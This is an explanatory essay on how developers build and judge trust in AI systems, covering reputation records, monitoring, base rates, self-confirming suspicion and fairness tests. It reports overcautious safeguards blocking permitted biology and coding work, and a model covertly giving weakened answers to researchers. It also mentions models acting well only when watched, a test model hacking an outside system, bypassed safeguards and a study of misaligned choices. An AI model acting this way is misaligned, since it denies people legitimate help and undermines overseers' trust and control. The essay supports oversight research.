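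Misplaced distrust of an AI system lasts longer than misplaced trust. If a developer gives important work to a bad system, failures will eventually reveal the mistake, perhaps after serious harm. If it refuses to give that work to a good system, nothing happens that could show it was wrong. After many such decisions, the developer's records may contain plenty of evidence against systems it trusted too much and none in favour of systems it trusted too little.

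A good record on easy work is only partial evidence of how an AI system will handle other work. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for software agents, would keep separate reputations for different contexts, so that success at writing patches wouldn't automatically count as evidence of skill at security audits. This makes each record more relevant but also shorter. With a separate record for each combination of five kinds of task and four sets of tools, a new agent would start with 20 empty records. *AgentReputation* lists this lack of initial evidence as an open problem.

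A developer can collect the missing evidence by giving a new system a limited number of high-stakes tasks under close monitoring. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a success adds 1 unit of value, a failure subtracts 999, and a monitor subtracts 0.2 per task and stops 90 percent of failures. An established system is worth 0.5 per task. The developer thinks the new system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.01 percent or 1 percent, and tries it on 300 tasks.

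| | If its failure rate is 0.01% | If its failure rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value per monitored task | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| Gain or loss over the trial, compared with the established system | +87 | −213 |
| Chance of completing the trial without a failure | 97% | 5% |

The trial costs 63 on average. A system that completes it without a failure is 95 percent likely to be the better kind, and is then worth about 0.74 per task if the monitor stays on. The trial is worth running if the developer expects to have more than about 500 such tasks afterwards. It would still be too early to remove the monitor, because the expected loss from the remaining 5 percent chance of a 1 percent failure rate would be greater than the cost of the monitor.

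A single unstopped failure causes a loss of 999, which the average doesn't show, so a developer that couldn't absorb such a loss shouldn't run the trial. It could start with tasks whose effects it can undo, but it would learn less from them about the tasks it wants to assign.

The choice of tasks also affects what the trial shows. The new system's record will look better than it should if staff give it only the easiest high-stakes tasks, and worse than it should if they use it only when the established system has failed. Choosing the trial tasks at random from all suitable ones avoids both problems, but it means sometimes giving an important task to the system that the developer trusts less.

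Random review of ordinary work serves a similar purpose for monitoring. In the urn model, an officer who visited a random neighbourhood each day would eventually learn the true rates. A developer needs to choose only some of its reviews at random, but it needs enough of them for each version, and the example of version B shows that 0.2 percent of a million actions may be too few. These extra reviews also leave fewer for more suspect systems.

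### Whose record it is

All these methods assume that the system that produced the record will also do the next task. But a developer may replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name, instructions and memory.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent still behaves the same after such a change. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, an assistant that follows rules even when this is inconvenient, and the same invented memories, such as having refused a manager's request to skip a verification step. Each agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then made a decision in one of 12 regulated fields and faced an objection to its choice.

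Over 5,760 runs, replacing one model with another sometimes changed how often the agent complied and sometimes made no detectable difference. Every model promised full compliance beforehand, so asking the agents would not have revealed the change. The persona and memories improved compliance a great deal with one model and hardly at all with the other two. None of the remembered events had happened, so the results show that a memory of good conduct is poor evidence of good conduct. The models came from different families, so the results don't show how much an ordinary update would change compliance.

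*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) defines an agent's persistent part as its identity, memory and "body" (its actions, policies and procedures), and treats the model, harness and device as replaceable. That may be a sensible way to design an agent that customers will recognise from year to year. But it would be unwise to carry over an agent's monitoring record unchanged when the model, harness or device is replaced, because these parts have a large effect on behaviour.

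Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, go further and argue that reputation cannot govern AI agents at all. They list eight conditions that reputation needs:

- The identity persists over time.
- Past behaviour predicts future behaviour.
- The same parties meet repeatedly.
- Both the agent and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe the behaviour.
- A bad reputation hurts the agent.
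- A new identity is costly.
- Others learn from seeing someone punished.

People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied. An AI agent's behaviour, by contrast, depends on its configuration (its model, instructions, tools and memory), which can change while its registered name or account stays the same. An operator can replace the configuration and keep a good name, or abandon a bad name and start again. Someone else can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original. An agent can also build an excellent record by completing thousands of trivial transactions within hours, then exploit that record in one valuable transaction.

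Hu and colleagues compare this to cases of dissociative identity disorder, in which courts have struggled to decide who is responsible when one body has several personalities. They agree that the operator could bear the consequences instead for today's commercial services, but argue that this gets harder as agents delegate to other agents, and fails for an agent that no one controls. They would replace reputation with limits on what agents can do, continuous monitoring and automatic intervention.

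The argument is strong for a stranger's agent in an open marketplace but much weaker for a developer's own systems, because the developer can see the configuration as well as the name. Hu and colleagues also distinguish two uses of reputation, predicting behaviour and discouraging misconduct. A record can predict how a system will behave even if the system feels no shame and learns nothing from punishment, just as a machine's repair history can help its owner decide when to replace it. Most of the eight conditions don't matter for prediction. The developer needs a configuration that stays much the same, tasks similar to the earlier ones, and an accurate record.

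Hu and colleagues come close to accepting this when they propose tying an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation after any change. A reset is worthwhile only if an unchanged configuration's reputation is informative. They also object that a model may behave well while watched and badly later. That is a serious problem, but it affects tests and safety evaluations as much as reputations.

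Reputation can discourage misconduct, though the reputation that matters may be the operator's rather than the AI system's. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either preserve its reputation or betray its customers once and start again. Reputation alone can keep the agent honest if returning to the market is costly and rebuilding trust is slow. Suppose an established agent earns its operator $10,000 a month, and a new identity costs $5,000 and earns nothing for six months. Ignoring interest, the operator loses $65,000 by betraying its customers, so only a larger gain would tempt it. If a new identity could win customers' trust in one month, a gain of just over $15,000 would be enough.

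When a record serves only to predict, it is hard to decide which changes require a reset. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it open. Suppose an agent adds a note to its memory after every task and has completed 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. If each note creates a new configuration, the developer has 3,000 records of one task each. If the notes don't matter, the developer has one record that puts the failure rate below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But attackers can plant false memories in an agent, so ignoring every change to memory would be a mistake.

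Kang and colleagues use a more practical test. They run the unchanged configuration twice to see how much its results vary by chance, and treat a new model as a real change only if its results differ by more than that. A developer could keep the old record when the difference is within chance variation and start a new one when it is larger. But a difference within that range would be weak evidence about rare failures. For those, it is safer to treat the changed system as a newcomer and its predecessor as one of the groups it belongs to, so that the old record still counts but new evidence can soon outweigh it.

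## How developers and AI systems respond to being trusted or suspected

A record of past conduct is less useful if the people and systems it describes react to how others treat them. A company that expects customers to reject its models no matter what it does has little reason to spend money making them safer. Its models may then be as unsafe as customers expected.

### A belief that confirms itself

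*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows when this can happen between employers and workers. The model has two initially identical groups of workers. Each worker decides whether to pay for training that would qualify them for a better job, and the cost varies by worker. Employers see a worker's group and an imperfect test score, but not whether the worker has trained. If employers believe that few members of a group have trained, they demand a higher score from that group. This can lower the return on training so much that few members train, which makes the belief correct.

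In Arrow's earlier theory, employers paid the distrusted group less for the same work. Coate and Loury assume equal pay but unequal access to the better job, which is closer to the situation of a buyer deciding whether to accept a model for high-stakes tasks.

Coate and Loury did not write about AI, but model suppliers can take the place of the workers. Suppose a supplier can invest in making its model trustworthy enough for a high-stakes task and in proving that it is. Call a model sound if its supplier has done this. The cost varies evenly between suppliers from 0 to 100, and acceptance by the buyer is worth 100. The supplier's return on the investment is

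100 × (share of sound models that pass the buyer's test − share of unsound models that pass)

A supplier invests if its cost is below this return. The buyer can choose a lenient or a strict test. The buyer gains 1 by accepting a sound model and loses 2 by accepting an unsound one.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass | 90% | 40% |
| Unsound models that pass | 30% | 5% |
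| Suppliers that invest | 60% | 35% |
| Buyer's gain per model offered, if 60% are sound | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Buyer's gain per model offered, if 35% are sound | −0.075 | 0.075 |

A buyer that expects 60 percent of models to be sound does best with the lenient test, and under that test 60 percent of suppliers invest. A buyer that expects 35 percent to be sound does best with the strict test, which leads 35 percent of suppliers to invest. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. The lenient test becomes the better choice once the buyer expects more than half of the models to be sound.

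Suppose the buyer uses the lenient test for domestic suppliers and the strict one for foreign suppliers, although both groups began with the same costs and abilities. The foreign suppliers would invest as much as the domestic ones if they also faced the lenient test. Under the strict test they invest less, so their models are sound less often, and the buyer's records support the policy. The buyer can't detect the problem from the models it accepts either, since 82 percent of the domestic ones and 81 percent of the foreign ones are sound. The strict test leaves both the buyer and the foreign suppliers worse off. The buyer gains a quarter as much per foreign model as per domestic one, and the average foreign supplier earns 11 after investment costs, compared with 48 for a domestic supplier.

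The outcome is worse if the buyer expects fewer than 20 percent of a group's models to be sound. Even the strict test then loses money, so the buyer rejects them all. Suppliers in the group then have no reason to invest, so none of their models are sound, which confirms the buyer's low expectation.

Some bans don't fit this pattern. If a government bans a hosted model because a foreign state could demand its users' data, the supplier can't remove that risk by spending more on safety. The pattern fits better when the complaint is about the model's behaviour. CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. A developer that expects American agencies to reject its models anyway would gain little from those agencies by fixing this, though it might still do so for other customers. Suppliers usually train one model for many markets, so suspicion should weaken their incentive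 to spend on safety most when suspicious buyers make up most of their sales.

One buyer usually can't break such a belief by itself, even if it understands the problem. As Coate and Loury explain, workers who don't know which employer they will meet respond to the standards they expect on average. If one of 100 equal buyers switched to the lenient test for foreign suppliers, the share of those suppliers that invest would rise only from 35 percent to 35.25 percent, and the buyer would lose money on them. The switch would be profitable only if buyers with more than 60 percent of the market made it together. A government that bought most of one kind of model could make the switch alone. So could a developer choosing among its own internal teams, since those teams have no other customer.

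### What checks deter

Customers who might misuse an AI system may also respond to how closely a developer checks them. The square-root rule for dividing checks assumes that checking doesn't change how likely each party is to offend. If checks do discourage violations, a developer also needs to know how much checking changes each group's conduct.

In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, Persico (2002) models two groups of citizens who decide whether to commit crimes based on what they could earn legally and how likely the police are to search them. He derives exact conditions under which making the police search both groups at the same rate reduces total crime. These conditions depend on how the distribution of legal earnings differs between the groups. A change in the search rate affects only the decisions of people who find crime and legal work almost equally attractive,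 and a group with a high crime rate can have few such people.

The same reasoning can apply to a developer with 10,000 customers and enough staff to check 1,000 of them. Suppose that without checks, 10 percent of a suspected group of 1,000 customers would break the rules, as would 4 percent of the other 9,000. Each additional 1 percent of a group that the developer checks lowers that group's violation rate by 0.05 percentage points in the suspected group and 0.2 points among the others.

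| | Check 10% of each group | Check only the suspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Violators in the suspected group | 95 | 50 |
| Violators among the others | 180 | 360 |
| Total violators | 275 | 410 |
| Violators caught | About 28 | 50 |

Checking only the suspected group catches almost twice as many violators but leads to about 50 percent more violations, because each check prevents 0.05 violations in that group and 0.2 among the others, regardless of which group has the higher base rate. A developer that judged its monitoring by the number of violators caught would choose the worse policy. It would also choose the worse policy if the two groups' responses to checks were swapped. Checking only the suspected group would then leave 360 violators instead of 395, but it would catch none, because nobody in that group would still break the rules.

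In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt makes this kind of argument against profiling in policing and sentencing. Shalizi, reviewing the book, adds that because the majority is larger, a small rise in its crime rate can outweigh a large fall in the minority's. He also notes that this can happen without people planning or coordinating it. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd likewise show that making police ignore race can sometimes help them intercept more drugs.

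The weak point in Harcourt's argument is the evidence on responsiveness. Moskos, another reviewer, finds it intriguing "more as theory than as practice". *Against Prediction* acknowledges that American data on police searches measure neither how often each group offends nor how much each responds to searches. Developers would have the same problem if they recorded only the violations they caught. They could learn more by randomly varying the sampling rate between similar customers, then comparing violation rates with a measure that doesn't depend on the sampling rate.

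Checks may also lead people to switch to other offences rather than stop offending. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, reports that airport metal detectors sharply reduced hijackings after 1973, but that bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more. A fixed profile that people can learn may also do worse than random checks. Harcourt found no evidence on whether racial profiling prevents or increases terrorism, so he argues that its benefits are unproven rather than that it always fails.

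Deterrence works differently for AI systems than for their developers. A model with fixed weights doesn't remember that a monitor caught another copy last week, unless someone puts that information in its instructions, memory or training data. It may behave differently if it infers that someone is watching, but the evidence on this is mixed. The developer can respond more dependably by retraining the model after one violation, which changes every copy. A check that leads to no correction may not change an AI system's behavior at all.

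### Training text that describes AI as untrustworthy

People's suspicions of AI could also affect models through their training data. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or escape control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a model could learn from such text that powerful AI systems tend to be misaligned, and then behave that way itself.

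Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters:

- The first learned from about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text.
- For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000.
- The third learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and misbehaved.
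- The fourth learned from ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems behaved well.

The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

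| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that descriptions of bad AI make a model worse is fairly weak. The extra text raised misaligned answers from 45 to 51 percent on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so both figures could come from a model with no strong tendency either way. Filtering made a bigger difference, but it removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as hostile text, so the result doesn't show which kind was responsible.

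The effect of good examples was much larger and carried over to the textbook questions. It also persisted after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the post-trained models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text.

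After post-training, the version trained on extra text about misbehaving AI surprisingly gave fewer misaligned answers than the version trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such text only near the end of the original training, misaligned answers increased, and the increase lasted through post-training. The timing of the text may therefore matter as much as its quantity.

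It is uncertain how far these results apply to the models that companies use. The models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. They also did not use the reinforcement learning that is now common at large AI companies. A model that picks the aligned answer to a short question might still break rules when it is stuck on a long task with real tools. The documents described AI systems misbehaving, not people monitoring them, so the experiment doesn't show that close monitoring makes a model less trustworthy.

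If the effect holds for larger models, a developer is in a better position than Coate and Loury's employer, because it can change its own training text without waiting for anyone else to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests filtering out pessimistic text about AI, but warns that this could make models worse at helping with safety research. It proposes training a separate variant for that research, under stronger safeguards. Tice and colleagues' results favour adding examples of AI behaving well instead. Adding them reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and did not require removing any safety research from the training text.

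### Ways to break a self-confirming belief

The simplest remedy for a buyer's low expectations of a group is a single standard open to every supplier. Coate and Loury note that treating workers with the same test scores identically would give both groups the same incentive to train, but they object that to enforce this, a regulator would have to see everything an employer considered. Enforcement should be easier with AI models if an independent laboratory runs a published test and the buyer must follow the result.

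A common standard could still be set at the wrong level. In the earlier example, suppose the buyer must use one test for all suppliers. If foreign suppliers make up less than 40 percent of suppliers, more than half of all models are initially sound, so the buyer chooses the lenient test and foreign investment rises to 60 percent. If they make up more than 40 percent, the buyer chooses the strict test and domestic investment falls to 35 percent.

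#### Lowered standards

A government might instead require the buyer to accept both groups' models at the same rate. Coate and Loury warn that such a rule can reduce suppliers' incentive to invest. Suppose the buyer used the lenient test for foreign suppliers and also accepted half of the models that failed it. It would then accept 95 percent of sound models and 65 percent of unsound ones. The return on investing would be only 30, so fewer suppliers would invest than under the strict test.

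Whether equal acceptance helps depends on the tests. The following table assumes that foreign suppliers are few, so the buyer complies by accepting more of their models and treats domestic suppliers as before. In the second case, both tests are better at detecting unsound models, and the buyer loses five times as much from accepting an unsound model as it gains from accepting a sound one.

| | Original tests | More accurate tests |
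|---|---|---|
| Lenient test passes (sound, unsound) | 90%, 30% | 90%, 10% |
| Strict test passes (sound, unsound) | 40%, 5% | 40%, 1% |
| Domestic suppliers that invest | 60% | 80% |
| Foreign suppliers that invest, without the rule | 35% | 39% |
| Foreign suppliers that invest, after the rule has taken full effect | 57% | 33% |

With the original tests, the rule raises the share of foreign suppliers that invest above 50 percent in the fifth round, if the buyer updates its belief after each round of purchases. The government can then drop the rule because the buyer will choose the lenient test voluntarily. If the government dropped it after two rounds, when the share was 45 percent, the buyer would return to the strict test and the share would fall back to 35 percent.

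With the more accurate tests, the rule makes matters worse. More domestic models are sound, so the buyer must accept 74 percent of foreign models to match the domestic rate, which means accepting more than half of the foreign models that fail the lenient test. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium, in which the buyer still believes that foreign models are worse and its lower standard for them helps keep them worse.

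Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) found some evidence against this prediction when they tested the model in a laboratory, in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. They easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears, but participants invested too much for the patronising outcome to appear. The paper attributes this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a guaranteed outcome. A company with a budget for safety work might be less prone to this effect than a person in an experiment.

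#### Subsidies

Coate and Loury find that subsidising workers who reach the better job is generally safer than subsidising employers who promote them. In the original example, paying each accepted foreign supplier a bonus of 43 would raise the return from investing under the strict test from 35 to just over 50. More than half of foreign suppliers would then invest, the buyer would switch to the lenient test, and the government could gradually withdraw the bonus. Paying the buyer 0.5 for each foreign model it accepted would also lead it to switch. But a payment of more than 2 would cover the whole loss from an unsound model, so the buyer would accept every foreign model and no foreign supplier would invest.

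A government could also pay part of the suppliers' costs. If it covered slightly more than 30 percent, over half of foreign suppliers would invest even under the strict test. Coate and Loury set aside such direct subsidies because a regulator can't see how hard someone studies. A government can check whether an independent laboratory has evaluated a model, though it can't as easily see how much care went into training it.

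Paying for better tests may be more useful than paying for more of them. Suppose a subsidised evaluation passed 60 percent of sound models instead of 40 percent, while still passing only 5 percent of unsound ones. The stronger incentive would raise the share of foreign suppliers that invest from 35 to 55 percent, and the buyer's gain per model offered would rise from 0.075 to 0.285.

#### Trials and guarantees

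If the buyer rejects every model from a group, a bonus for acceptance can't help, because no supplier expects to receive it. Coate and Loury conclude that requiring acceptance of some members of the group would then seem to be the only option. For AI models, the buyer could be required to try a supplier's model on some real tasks, under close monitoring, before deciding whether to keep it.

A trial encourages investment only if its result distinguishes sound models from unsound ones and the buyer's later decision depends on that result. Suppose the trial is worth 20 to any supplier and a full contract afterwards another 80. The buyer keeps every model that completes the trial without a serious failure. A sound model fails once in 10,000 tasks and an unsound one once in 1,000.

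| Length of trial | Sound models that pass | Unsound models that pass | Suppliers that invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks | 97% | 74% | 18% |
| 3,000 tasks | 74% | 5% | 55% |

The short trial leads to about half as much investment as the strict test, despite looking generous, because most unsound models pass it. The longer trial leads to much more investment than the short one, but it exposes the buyer to more failures and rejects a quarter of the sound models.

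A supplier could also guarantee to compensate the buyer in full if its model turns out to be unsound. The buyer could then safely accept any model with this guarantee. If the compensation costs the supplier everything it gained from acceptance, the supplier profits only if its model is sound. In the example, every supplier would then invest. But the guarantee pays out only after someone discovers that the model is unsound, which could take years if its serious failures are rare. A small supplier with a sound model might also be unable to afford the guarantee.

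## Unequal treatment and false suspicion

When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor flags more harmless sessions than bad ones. Suppose a group of AI systems runs a million sessions, and 100 of them are bad. The monitor catches 95 percent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. A second group under the same monitor has 1,000 bad sessions in a million.

| | 100 bad sessions | 1,000 bad sessions |
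|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 95 | 950 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 8.7% |

A flag is equally strong evidence in both groups. The monitor is 95 times as likely to flag a bad session as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 95. Those odds start at about 1 to 10,000 in the first group and 1 to 1,000 in the second. Misbehaviour is therefore still unlikely after a single flag in either group, but a developer has a good statistical reason to take a flag more seriously in the second.

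How the developer should respond depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose letting a bad session continue causes a loss of 1,000 and stopping a harmless one causes a loss of 1. Stopping a session is then worthwhile if the probability that it is bad exceeds about 0.1 percent, which is true of flagged sessions in both groups. If the developer closed the customer's account instead, and wrongly closing one caused a loss of 500, the threshold would be 33 percent, and one flag wouldn't be enough in either group. If a second monitor of the same accuracy also flagged the session, the probability would rise to 47 percent in the first group and 90 percent in the second. These figures assume that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not true of monitors built on similar models.

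### Counting the same suspicion twice

A reviewer who knows that a session comes from a distrusted group may need less evidence to confirm a flag. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, analysed the same problem with fingerprints by fitting a statistical model to data on examiners' accuracy. At their usual threshold, examiners were about 500 times as likely to declare a match when two prints came from the same person as when they didn't. Lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation would reduce this ratio to 38.7.

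An examiner might lower the threshold after hearing that the suspect had confessed, although a confession doesn't affect how similar two prints are. A jury that heard about both the match and the confession would then count the confession twice.

Thompson did not discuss AI, but his figures show how much this could matter to a developer. Suppose reviewers used the usual threshold for the group with 100 bad sessions in a million and the lower one for the group with 1,000. A session they judged bad would have a 4.8 percent chance of being bad in the first group but only 3.7 percent in the second, despite the second group's higher base rate. If they used the usual threshold for both, the chance in the second group would be 33 percent. A developer may still want the lower threshold because it catches more bad sessions, but must then give each finding less weight. It is safer to hide the maker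 and version from reviewers and take the group's base rate into account afterwards.

### Who bears the cost

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained its classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85 percent and helped people trying to understand a symptom or laboratory result. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

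Programmers had similar trouble for a different reason. According to CyberScoop, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 in June after Amazon and another researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic responded by shutting the model off for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the classifier it then added flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* was reporting 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. The size of the drop suggests that many of the earlier blocks were avoidable, but outsiders can't tell how many remain without knowing the original number of false positives.

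Anthropic also lost some goodwill because of the suspicion. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, reports that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Cyber defenders also worried about the government's role. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, complains that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

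False alarms can also spoil the evidence that others use to judge a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers of Fable 5 got no answer when a classifier flagged a question they had sent through the programming interface. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, flagged questions went to Opus 4.8 instead. Only a separate log showed the switch, so a tester who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

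#### Closed accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4 to 11 percent between the two periods.

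These figures leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, there would be about 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because an honest user has more reason to appeal than someone who opened a thousand accounts to send spam. But some wrongly banned users surely gave up, and reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals. A ban also isn't always an accusation of misuse, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one of the grounds for a ban.

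One customer's behaviour can also affect everyone who shares an account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily cut off an entire organisation from its strongest cyber models if it doesn't attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. With identifiers, OpenAI may be able to suspend only the user concerned. A small developer without identifiers could lose access for all its customers because of one customer's behaviour.

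#### Researchers, open models and other countries

Fable 5 originally treated some AI researchers as a threat without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that access to a tool he used for his work was limited without his knowledge. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use the model for the same purpose. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

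Suspicion of a whole category of open models would affect the people who build with them as well as their makers. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, opposes a categorical US ban on open models from China, partly because American startups and scientists regularly use open models. It would regulate conduct instead. Regulating conduct works better for risks that depend on how someone uses a model than for a hidden backdoor, which could harm a user who had done nothing wrong.

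Exclusion can also leave people less able to defend themselves. Anthropic's restricted Mythos model found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks use before European institutions had access to it. The Next Web reports that no European institution could see the findings. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for cybersecurity. Giving everyone access would also help attackers, so this harm alone doesn't show that the restrictions are wrong.

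#### Reviewers and the public

People would need almost four years to read the first group's 10,094 flagged sessions at 50 a week, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers review agent histories. Automatic filters shorten the list, but most of the remaining alarms can still be wrong. When Mythos scanned the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, human reviewers found that four were false or had no effect on security. Mythos was searching for software flaws rather than misbehaving agents, but checking its reports is similar to reviewing flagged sessions.

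Checking the first group's 9,999 false flags at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, which the developer could have spent checking something it wrongly considered safe. A news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026) describes a Meta model that reached the internet during a test and hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test. The case shows that misplaced trust can harm outsiders, but there is no evidence that false alarms distracted anyone from the error.

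### Testing for a double standard

A developer accused of treating one model family unfairly might compare families by how often it checks them, how often those checks find misbehaviour, and how often it checks their harmless sessions, but all three comparisons can be misleading.

Suppose families A and B each run 10,000 sessions, of which 200 are bad. Most sessions in both families have a 1 percent risk of being bad, but 2,000 of A's have a 6 percent risk and 500 of B's have a 21 percent risk. The developer reviews every session with a risk above 5 percent, whichever family it comes from. The last column shows what would happen if the developer distrusted B's maker and also reviewed 1,500 of B's low-risk sessions.

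| | Family A | Family B, same rule | Family B, double standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions reviewed | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Reviews that find misbehaviour (hit rate) | 6% | 21% | 6% |
| Harmless sessions reviewed (false-alarm rate) | 19% | 4% | 19% |
| Low-risk sessions reviewed | 0% | 0% | 16% |

When the developer applies the same rule to A and B, A gets four times as many reviews as B and has a much lower hit rate. An auditor might conclude that the developer reviews A on flimsy evidence. With the double standard, A and B match on all three measures and the auditor would find nothing wrong, although the developer now reviews low-risk sessions only if they come from B.

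Gary Becker proposed comparing hit rates because comparing how often groups are checked may miss legitimate reasons for the difference. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that researchers who compare decision rates usually assume they have all the relevant information. Hit rates have a different weakness, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. A fair rule treats sessions just above the threshold alike, but the hit rate is an average that also includes sessions far above it. In the example, B's hit rate is higher because its risky sessions are much riskier than A's.

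In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that hit rates could be misleading in practice as well as in theory.

The spread of estimated risk also depends on how well the developer understands a group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme risk scores. If A's scores are clustered near 6 percent for this reason, its worst sessions score about the same as its milder ones. A developer with a threshold of 10 percent would review none of A's sessions, although A has as many bad ones as B. Poor information about a group can therefore lead to less scrutiny of it as well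 as more.

#### Adjusting for measured risk

The last row of the table shows the double standard because it compares sessions with the same risk. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* makes this kind of comparison with real data. It estimates each person's risk from all the available information, then compares how often people with the same risk face a given decision.

The paper applies the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded shrank the gap from 13 to 14 percentage points to 3 or 4, but adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon widened the original gap to about 15.

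The first adjustment hid most of the gap because it controlled for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which predicted weapons poorly. An auditor of AI monitoring could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer gave extra scrutiny to models without English documentation, but documentation did not predict misbehaviour. An auditor who compared only models with the same documentation status would miss the rule's effect on foreign models.

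The method needs good estimates of risk, but the police data show whether someone had a weapon only if an officer frisked them. The researchers checked how much errors in their estimates would matter, and they would still have found a large gap if the true risks differed from the estimates by half the average rate at which frisks found weapons. A developer that knew of only three violations by a version couldn't get the same reassurance from such a check.

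### When fair standards conflict

In the example, A and B had the same number of bad sessions. If base rates differ, even a developer with perfect information about risk can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) considers three fairness standards. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that in each group 10 percent of the sessions with a risk score of 10 percent are bad. The second requires bad sessions to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same of harmless sessions.

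Suppose a group has N sessions, of which M are bad. Call the average score of bad sessions x and that of harmless sessions y. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of bad sessions:

M × x + (N − M) × y = M

which rearranges to

y = (1 − x) × M/(N − M)

M/(N − M) is the odds that a session is bad. If x and y are the same in both groups, these odds must be too, unless x is 1 and y is 0. The three standards can therefore all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every session perfectly.

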